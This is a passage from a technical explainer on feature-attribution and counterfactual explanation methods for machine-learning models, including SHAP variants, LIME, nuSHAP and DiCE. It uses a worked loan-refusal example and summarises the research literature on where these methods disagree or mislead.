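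TreeSHAP's values are exact only for its own value function. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that TreeSHAP reflects some of the dependence between features because it uses the share of training examples that follow each branch. But Aas and colleagues found that it can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that TreeSHAP implicitly assumes a distribution "generated by the tree". Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, breaks the links between known and unknown features, so a chart labelled "TreeSHAP" could come from either calculation.

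### From single applicants to global plots

Each SHAP value applies to a single prediction, but software can compute the values for a whole table of records and plot them together. In a summary plot, each feature has a row, and each record is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the record's value for that feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses such plots for a model that predicts whether people will die within five years.

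A summary plot of the original loan model would have two clusters in each row. For income, 80% of the dots would be at +4 and 20% at −16. For debt, 20% would be at +24 and 80% at −6. For tenure, half would be at +5 and half at −5.

Each row averages zero because the values measure departures from the average. To rank features globally, software therefore averages the sizes of the values and ignores their signs, which gives 9.6 for debt, 6.4 for income and 5.0 for tenure. Debt ranks first globally, although income had the larger effect on the refused applicant's score.

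The order is the same as for permutation importance, but the average size of the SHAP values can be calculated without the true outcomes. It measures how far a feature moves the model's output rather than how much the feature improves accuracy. A model that has learned a meaningless pattern from its training data can have large SHAP values for a feature that doesn't improve its accuracy on new cases.

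### Background data and the comparison it implies

The refused applicant's SHAP values depend on who is in the background data. The lender could just as well compare the applicant with the people it approved, or with one particular person:

| Background data | Average score | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 57.0 | −16.0 | −6.0 | +5.0 |
| Approved applicants only | 83.3 | −17.8 | −30.0 | +4.4 |
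| One applicant with high income, low debt and short tenure | 80.0 | −20.0 | −30.0 | +10.0 |

Each row adds up to the applicant's 40 points and correctly answers a different question. The first explains why the applicant scored less than the average applicant. The second explains why the applicant scored less than the people who got a loan, and debt is the main reason because all of those people had low debt. The second comparison is probably more useful to someone who has just been refused. The first comes naturally from using the training data as the background, and many readers of a chart will not realise that another background could have been chosen.

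The third row is an example of what Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown features from a single reference record. They proved a uniqueness theorem for it that refers to the model itself and requires further properties, for instance that changing a feature's units must not change the amount attributed to it. To explain a refusal, they suggest using a reference record that has the applicant's own values for features the applicant cannot change. Those features, such as age, then get zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could influence. However, somebody has to choose the reference record, and there may be no obvious candidate.

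### Two answers for a copied feature

All the examples so far have independent features. In real loan files, income, age, tenure and debt are related, so whoever implements SHAP has to decide whether a known feature should affect the values filled in for unknown ones.

Take a model that uses only 20 × income, and suppose that tenure is an exact copy of income in the data, so everyone with a low income has a short tenure. As before, 80% of applicants have a high income. One way to handle an unknown income is to fill it in from the background data regardless of tenure. The other is to condition on what is known, which means using only records that match the applicant's tenure. The expected points for an applicant with a low income are:

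| Known features | Filling in from background data | Conditioning on known features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 16 |
| income | 0 | 0 |
| tenure | 16 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |
| **SHAP value of income** | **−16** | **−8** |
| **SHAP value of tenure** | **0** | **−8** |

Filling in gives tenure no share because the model does not use it, while conditioning gives it half because a short tenure indicates a low income just as reliably as the income column does. Researchers call the first kind of value marginal (or interventional) and the second conditional (or observational).

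Lundberg and Lee's paper defines SHAP values with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so KernelSHAP assumes that the features are independent and fills in the absent ones with values from the background data. When features are dependent, the software therefore calculates something other than what the paper defines.

Aas and colleagues treated this as an error to correct. They warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and developed better ways to estimate the conditional expectations, which are available in the R package *shapr*. One method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, and another gives more weight to training records that resemble the applicant in the known features. They also proposed summing the values of related features and presenting them as a group, which would give income and tenure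 a combined value of −16 in the example above.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. A person's actual tenure and income may influence each other or have a common cause, but the output depends only on the values entered into the program. To measure tenure's contribution, they argued, one should set the tenure input and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution. Changing the entry for tenure does not change the entry for income, so tenure gets zero.

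They supported this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphones. The marginal values were much closer to the correct answers, which the tests defined as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. That is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments show that the two definitions can give very different values, but not which definition is right. The case for marginal values therefore depends on the causal argument.

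Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditioning on practical grounds. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. Conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such a result could make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores. This does not contradict the dummy property, because tenure in the loan example changes the conditional value function even though it does not change the model.

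Their other objection concerns rare values. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, and nobody else has exactly the applicant's debt, either feature alone identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first is then credited with the entire difference, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same value. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of random noise was enough to produce this tie. Matching on similar rather than identical values reduces the problem, but then the result depends on how similar the records have to be.

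Filling in values from the background data has the same serious problem as permutation importance and LIME. It creates impossible records, such as low incomes with long tenures in the example. Kumar and colleagues give the case of a feature that is the product of two others. If the software fills in one of the three separately, the record will almost certainly be inconsistent.

The models 20 × income, 20 × tenure and 10 × income + 10 × tenure give the same score to every real applicant because the income and tenure columns are identical. For an applicant with a low income, the marginal values for income and tenure are −16 and 0 in the first model, 0 and −16 in the second, and −8 and −8 in the third. The conditional values are −8 and −8 in all three. Someone who wants to know what the lender's formula contains needs the marginal values, but someone who thinks models with identical decisions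 should have identical explanations will prefer the conditional ones.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Another problem they raise is that conditional values can depend on which columns the modeler includes. If the lender adds a copy of the income column to the loan model with the bonus, every applicant's score stays the same, but debt's conditional value changes from −7.6 to about −7.1, and the two income columns together get −18.1 instead of −17.6. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are suitable only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

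### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues reply that neither value function is wrong and that the choice should depend on the purpose. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

Their example of a case where the explanation should describe the model is a bank. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, using loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then changed as many as ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is partly built into the test, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost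 certain to do better. The experiment does confirm that conditional values can direct an applicant to features that have no effect on the lender's decision. It does not show that applicants can make the changes, and some features, such as age, cannot be set to the average.

Their example for the data uses real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to use only one gene from a group of related genes. Ranking the genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the unused genes also received credit. This would help researchers looking for genes to test in a laboratory. However, marginal values did about as well when the team trained a different type of linear model that spreads its coefficients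 over related genes. This approach took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours.

A lender that has to explain a refusal is in the same position as the bank, so marginal values suit it better. An auditor may have reason to compute conditional values as well. In Chen and colleagues' mortality example, body mass index had nonzero conditional values even though the model did not use it, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. Conditional values could likewise reveal that a lender's model depends indirectly on a protected characteristic that the lender removed from the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find these proxies.

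*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, based on how the features affect each other. If income and tenure are related only through a common cause, changing tenure does not change income, and the values are the marginal ones, −16 for income and 0 for tenure. If longer tenure causes higher income, tenure receives part of the credit even though the formula does not contain it, and both values are −8. The method is difficult to apply because lenders rarely know the causal relationships among all their features.

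When features are independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that even then, exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that plays no part in the prediction being explained. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values and found little consensus on which to use in practice. These included versions with a fixed reference record, independently drawn features, and background records selected by the model's output.

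## When LIME and SHAP disagree or mislead

LIME and SHAP give different main reasons for the loan refusal, though both methods worked correctly. For the applicant's score of 40, LIME ranks high debt first (−30, against −20 for low income), while SHAP ranks low income first (−16, against −6 for high debt). Both rank tenure last.

For an applicant who has high debt, as most applicants do, LIME measures the effect of switching to low debt. SHAP measures departure from the average applicant, so it assigns debt little importance.

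An applicant who wants to know what to change should therefore read LIME's list here, while a lender who wants to know why this applicant scored so far below the usual 57 should read SHAP's. A refusal letter that takes its "main reasons" from either method is easy to misread unless it says which question they answer.

LIME and SHAP disagree less for some applicants. Both methods rank debt first for 84% of past applicants, and the signs match for all of them. But they rank all three features in the same order for only 4%, the applicants with low income and low debt.

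### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named this kind of conflict and tried to measure it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial that gave a bankruptcy opposite signs.

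Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which equals 1 when two explanations agree completely. The last column compares LIME and SHAP for the refused applicant's score, using the top two features for the first four measures and all three features for the others:

| Measure | What it counts | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
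| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole order (Spearman's coefficient) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

So the same two explanations agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure.

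Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four methods based on gradients, which are the slopes of a neural network's output with respect to its inputs. The experiments covered two tables (COMPAS scores for 4,937 defendants and German credit records for 1,000 loan applicants), a collection of news texts and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods' feature rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Sampling noise, such as LIME's variation from run to run, is unlikely to be the main cause, because the team ran the sampling methods until more samples barely changed the result and, with only seven features, could compute the COMPAS Shapley values exactly.

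Feature agreement looked better, but the team compared the top five of only seven features, so even two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average.

The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which have 20 features, and more still on text, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both scored the same ready-made segments of each picture and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 with each other.

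LIME and SHAP rank the loan model's features differently even though the model is very simple, so model complexity cannot fully explain why the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with complexity because each method then misdescribes the model in a different way, which may be true for neural networks.

In a separate survey, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. The researchers had chosen the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so the survey is better evidence of how people choose between explanations than of how often explanations disagree. When explanations disagreed, participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and a method called Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and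 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because people often use these tools to find out whether a model has learned something they did not expect.

Fourteen participants had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide between the explanations, and two suggested measuring which one was more faithful to the model. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses gave arbitrary rules or no answer. That is 12 of these 14 people, so it is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

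### Settling a disagreement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most reported disagreements should be expected because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing how each method handles a feature it treats as unknown.

This check resolves the disagreement over the loan score. If the background data are one applicant with high income, low debt and short tenure, instead of all past applicants, the SHAP values exactly equal LIME's coefficients. For the decision to approve or refuse, the same change makes the two methods rank the features in the same order, but their values still differ. SHAP gives −0.83 for debt, −0.33 for income and +0.17 for tenure, while LIME gives −0.89, −0.04 and +0.04. The values differ because the features interact in the decision, and the two methods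 give different weights to the combinations in which income affects the outcome.

Feature rankings may be more stable than the scores behind them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of binning age, a continuous feature, before it enters a model. In all six conditions, the SHAP value of age changed by more than sampling noise could explain. In one condition, up to 94% of cases had a large change in a SHAP value while the predicted class stayed the same, yet the rankings barely changed. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than binning did. These results support the data scientists who ignored the raw numbers, although they concern changes within one method, not differences between two.

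Another approach is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. Its stated aim is practical, and it takes no position on whether the explanations are true. Agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

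A lender using a single explanation method can still get a different explanation by choosing a different model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP values across 20 data sets for pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. An auditor could find sex among the top three features of a logistic regression but not among those of a boosted model that reached the same result. A better explanation method would not remove this difference, because the two models work differently.

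### A feature that fixes the output but scores zero

The loan example can leave the impression that SHAP is always safe if the reader remembers the comparison with the average. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that the values themselves are flawed. One of their examples is a tree with two yes-or-no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
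|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain has 1 for both features, and its output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees that output, because feature 2 makes a difference only when feature 1 is 0. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75, and SHAP has 0.25 to divide:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 known first | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
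| Feature 2 known first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.50 |
| Average (SHAP values) | 0 | +0.25 |

The feature that settles the output gets nothing, and the other gets everything. Dependent features play no part in this, nor does sampling error.

Létoffé and colleagues use a logical test to determine which features should count as relevant. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, with no feature that could be removed without losing the guarantee. A *contrastive explanation* is a similarly minimal set of features such that changing their values can change the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, in which case it also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. In the tree, only feature 1 belongs to an explanation of either kind, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

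This criticism goes back to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) added an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues also report examples with real-valued inputs and continuous outputs, so the problem is not limited to small binary tables. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP.

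SHAP's definition suggests a reply, which is that a feature's contribution to a difference from the average is separate from its logical relevance. In the tree, SHAP explains why the output is 0.25 above average. Learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output only while feature 1 is unknown. Learning feature 1 brings the expectation to exactly 1, which is an increase if feature 2 is unknown and a decrease if it is known. These two changes cancel when SHAP averages them, so zero is the correct value for feature 1's average contribution. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading whenever it conflicts with logical relevance, so by their definition SHAP is at fault for not measuring something it isn't defined to measure.

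But this reply defends the mathematics of SHAP better than it defends the way SHAP is usually presented. Most people who see a bar of length zero will conclude that the feature did not matter, but in the tree it did. The examples prove that this can happen, but not how often it happens in models trained on real data.

Amoukou and Brunel make a similar criticism without using the logical test. They consider a model that uses one linear formula when a certain feature is negative and another formula, with different features, when it is positive. SHAP can credit features that appear only in the formula the model doesn't use for the case being explained, because the averages include groups in which the deciding feature is still unknown. Their alternative, R-LOCO, sorts cases into regions where the same features matter and gives each case the importance scores of its region.

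They find the same weakness in LIME, and the small tree shows it too. With the kernel from LIME's original paper and the package's default width for two columns, LIME gives 0.58 to feature 2 and 0.08 to feature 1. A very narrow kernel would give nearly 0 to feature 2 and −0.5 to feature 1, the correct effects of switching each feature alone. Feature 1's value changes sign at a width of about 0.95, slightly below the default of 1.06.

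### nuSHAP and its overlap with SHAP

*The Explanation Game* (2025) proposed a replacement called nuSHAP. It keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, which now assigns a group of features 1 if their values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the tree, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the loan decision, debt gets 1 and the other two features get 0, because the lender refuses everyone with high debt.

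The loan *score* is harder for nuSHAP, because someone has to decide how far a score may move and still count as the same:

| Scores that count as the same as 40 | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 40 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| within 10 points | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| within 20 points | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With no tolerance, nuSHAP cannot distinguish a feature worth 30 points from one worth 10. The ranking therefore depends on a tolerance that the user sets, much as it depends on the kernel width in LIME and the background data in SHAP. The strict test also considers every possible combination of values, including those that no real applicant could have.

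When a model is too complex to check a guarantee over all possible inputs in reasonable time, nuSHAP checks it only against a sample of records. A group of features passes if no record in the sample contradicts it, even if some record outside the sample would. Sampling makes the method practical, but relevance in a sample is a weaker property than relevance for the model.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings of the two tools on 11 data sets and found "essentially no correlation". Their own table does not support such a strong statement. The measure is rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and in this test looked at the top five features, with most of the weight on the first three. They ranked SHAP's scores both with their signs and by size alone, so each data set has two averages. The last column below gives the approximate overlap that two random orders would have, calculated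 from the number of features:

| Data set | Features | Average overlap | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris (flower species) | 4 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 (an artificial logic problem) | 6 | 0.70 and 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral (an artificial logic problem) | 6 | 0.53 and 0.50 | 0.30 |
| spambase (email) | 57 | 0.41 and 0.42 | 0.03 |
| adult (personal incomes) | 14 | 0.37 and 0.31 | 0.13 |
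| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 |

The claim holds for MNIST. On the other five data sets in this table, the overlap is clearly higher than chance, and on iris the two tools mostly agree. The averages hide large differences between cases. The lowest overlap for any email was 0.05 or less, so for some emails the tools selected almost entirely different features. Overall, nuSHAP and SHAP seem to disagree often, and most on data with many features.

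Other researchers have responded to the criticism by designing further scores. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several, including work based on measures of voting power from political science. The original critics still hold their position. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva again presented nuSHAP as the successor to SHAP.

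### What a score cannot say about a change

Many people use importance scores to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference has no general justification for a large class of models.

The theorem applies to every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness*, also called efficiency, means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average. *Linearity* here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME does not, so the theorem does not apply to it.

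The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around the applicant's value and some of the background data to lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a flexible choice of straight pieces further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not cover the loan model, because its features are yes-or-no and its score is linear.

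A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, and an applicant scores 40 while the average is 57. By completeness, the SHAP value of income must be −17. This is true whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as income changes near the applicant's level, as long as the rest of the curve keeps the average at 57. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the applicant and any SHAP value, there is a model that has both.

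They state the result as a limit on tests. Someone looks at the scores and decides whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly recognising a rising model, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly recognising a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model of its type. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

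A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the scores can guarantee better. The same limit applies to judging whether the model reacts to a feature at all. A positive SHAP value therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a value of zero imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Auditors have a further reason for caution, because a developer can build a model so that LIME and SHAP explanations hide a feature it uses.

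A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary models behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this question with a very simple family of curves, *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x* with a random *a*, to which the theorem does not apply. For a suitable spread of background data, the score and the slope still have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method stood out on images.

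Part of SHAP's poor result may come from how the team interpreted the scores. In the first task, they took a score above a threshold as a sign that raising the feature would help. In a linear model, however, a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value precisely when more income would help. Knowing this, a reader could divide the value by the distance from the average to recover the slope. The theorem rules out any such correction for flexible models, but the team did not try one. The LIME result also needs a caveat because the team drew its altered copies close to each case, whereas the standard package spreads them across the training data.

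*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports its own impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail even for very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. It recommends scoring groups of features instead, and criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for purely negative results that offer no clear way forward. This criticism is not quite fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend an alternative to importance scores.

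### Querying the model directly

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, a tester can draw *n* random values near the original one and look for an output that moves by more than a chosen amount ε. This test never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature. If δ is the size of the neighbourhood and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have, the probability of detecting a real reaction is at least

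$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For a slope of at most 1, a neighbourhood of 0.05 and a change of 0.01 in the output, the bracketed term is 0.6, and five queries detect the reaction more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, need roughly 20,000 queries for the same reliability. Running that many queries is practical for a small model but not for a slow one, and a table with hundreds of columns would need too many unless the tester narrows the question.

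The refused applicant needs just three queries, each changing one feature. Of these changes, only low debt gets the loan.

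## DiCE and counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual methods automate the manual search in those three queries. When features are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, a record can be changed in endless ways, so a method needs a rule for which changed record to return and an algorithm for finding it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a model's decision by returning the record closest to the original that would get a different decision. They wanted explanations to help people understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and argued that none of this requires showing how the model works inside.

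### The closest record with a different outcome

Training adjusts a model's weights while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the record instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original record, *x′* the changed one, *f* the model, *y′* the desired output and *d* a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The algorithm solves for *x′*, then increases λ and solves again until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so it runs from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

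The choice of distance affects the answer. Suppose the loan model's features could take any value and the target is a score of exactly 65, which is 25 points more than the applicant has:

| | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closest record by squared changes | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| Closest record by absolute changes | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |

Minimizing squared distance changes every feature, while minimizing absolute distance changes only debt, which moves the score most per unit. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute distance because people understand a short list of changes more easily. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of past records from the median, so that a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. The division fails for the loan model's income column because most applicants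 have the value 1, which makes the MAD zero.

Both answers in the table are also impossible, since debt can only be 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a neural network that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search twice, with race fixed first at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their examples, the counterfactual included being white, which revealed the model's bias. With an unscaled distance, the search also returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.

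### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

The closest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. Someone who cannot earn more might be able to borrow less, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a set of *k* different counterfactuals. Their method and software package are called DiCE. The method minimises

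$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>k</sub> are the counterfactuals.

The first term encourages validity, meaning that the decision changes. A squared loss like Wachter and colleagues' also penalizes scores above the target, even though an applicant who needs 65 is happy with 70. DiCE instead uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the output passes the threshold by a fixed margin.

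The second term measures proximity to the original input. For numerical features, distance is the average change, with each feature's change divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD). For categorical features, it is the share of features that differ from the original.

The third term rewards diversity. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

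Three kinds of applicant get the loan, and all have low debt. If DiCE has to return two of them, and the validity term is zero because all three are approvals, the paper's weights (λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 1) give:

| Changes in the two counterfactuals | Average distance | Diversity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| low debt; low debt and high income | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| low debt; low debt, high income and short tenure | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.31 |
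| low debt and high income; low debt, high income and short tenure | 0.83 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

The second pair has the lowest loss, so DiCE would present a *shorter* time in the job as part of one way to get the loan. The shorter tenure loses the applicant 10 points and is included only because it makes the two counterfactuals less alike. The first pair would have the lowest loss if λ<sub>1</sub> were above about 1.2 or if DiCE were not allowed to change tenure. Users can list the features that may change, set a permitted range for each and give weights to features that are harder to change.

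The original algorithm uses gradient descent, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. That rules out boosted trees, whose output changes in steps. The package now also has three search modes that need only the model's outputs. The first changes features at random until the decision flips. The second uses a k-d tree, an index for finding nearby points, to look up the closest training records with the desired outcome. These are real past cases, but they may differ from the applicant in many features at once. The third is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far.

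Mothilal and colleagues tested the gradient version on four data sets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, even when they asked for ten, while methods without a diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures. The trade-off was that DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input. *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (2022) reports much lower validity for DiCE, between 62% and 91%, so users should run every counterfactual through the model before showing it to anyone.

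Mothilal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each set of counterfactuals, to stand in for a person guessing how the model treats similar cases. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME's linear model. People may reason differently, and the researchers call a study with people the gold standard.

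### When the top feature does not change the decision

A higher income alone would not get the refused applicant the loan, although income is SHAP's top feature for the score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance scores are poorly suited to explaining decisions in general. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that is *causal*, meaning that changing all of them changes the decision, and *irreducible*, meaning that changing only some of them does not. For the refused applicant, the only such set is debt by itself. Lowering debt and raising income together would also get the loan, but the higher income is unnecessary.

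One reply is that SHAP should explain the decision instead of the score, and for the loan model this does put debt first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that it helps, but they show that a problem remains. Their examples can be restated as three rules for refusing credit to an applicant who has three warning signs, A, B and C:

| The lender refuses if the applicant has | SHAP values for the refusal | What would reverse it |
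|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing both A and B |
| both A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing A, or removing B |
| only A, only B, or all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing any one of the three |

The SHAP values are the same, although the applicant's options differ. Under the third rule, removing C would reverse the refusal, but C's score is zero because its effects cancel out, as in Létoffé and colleagues' small tree. That rule is odd for a lender, but the first two are ordinary.

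The difference between SHAP values and counterfactual explanations also appeared in data from LendingClub. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model to predict default and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and changing either would have secured the loan. If the cut-off had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have had to change both, but the SHAP values would still have been 0.5 each.

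A counterfactual search can also be more repeatable. In another of their tests, a model used people's Facebook likes to decide who would see an advert for the over-50s, and one person it chose was 34. Five runs of SHAP on this decision, each with 4,100 samples, produced different lists of the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney's page was in all of them. Their counterfactual search always produces the same result, and it took a tenth of a second to find pages whose removal would each have stopped the advert from being shown.

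This approach has a problem similar to SHAP's background-data problem, because someone has to choose the values that replace the applicant's. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mostly use averages. In the loan example, an average income adds 16 points and an average debt adds 6, bringing the score to 62. The applicant is still refused, so using averages produces no counterfactual explanation. They focus on decisions that depart from a system's default, such as flagging a card payment, but for a lender that turns down 82% of applicants, refusal is the default. They also tried replacing each value with the one expected for a similar applicant whom the system would approve. The loan amount, SHAP's top feature for four refused applicants, then dropped out of the explanations, and low income became the main reason.

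### Turning counterfactuals into importance scores

Counterfactual explanations and Shapley values are both based on the decisions that result from changing different groups of features. A counterfactual explanation names an irreducible set, which is a group that reverses the decision and contains no smaller group that does. A Shapley value averages one feature's effect over all the groups. If changing more features never turns an approval back into a refusal, the complete list of irreducible sets determines the Shapley values of the decision, given the same replacement values. Shapley values do not determine the irreducible sets, since the first two rules above have the same Shapley values but different irreducible sets.

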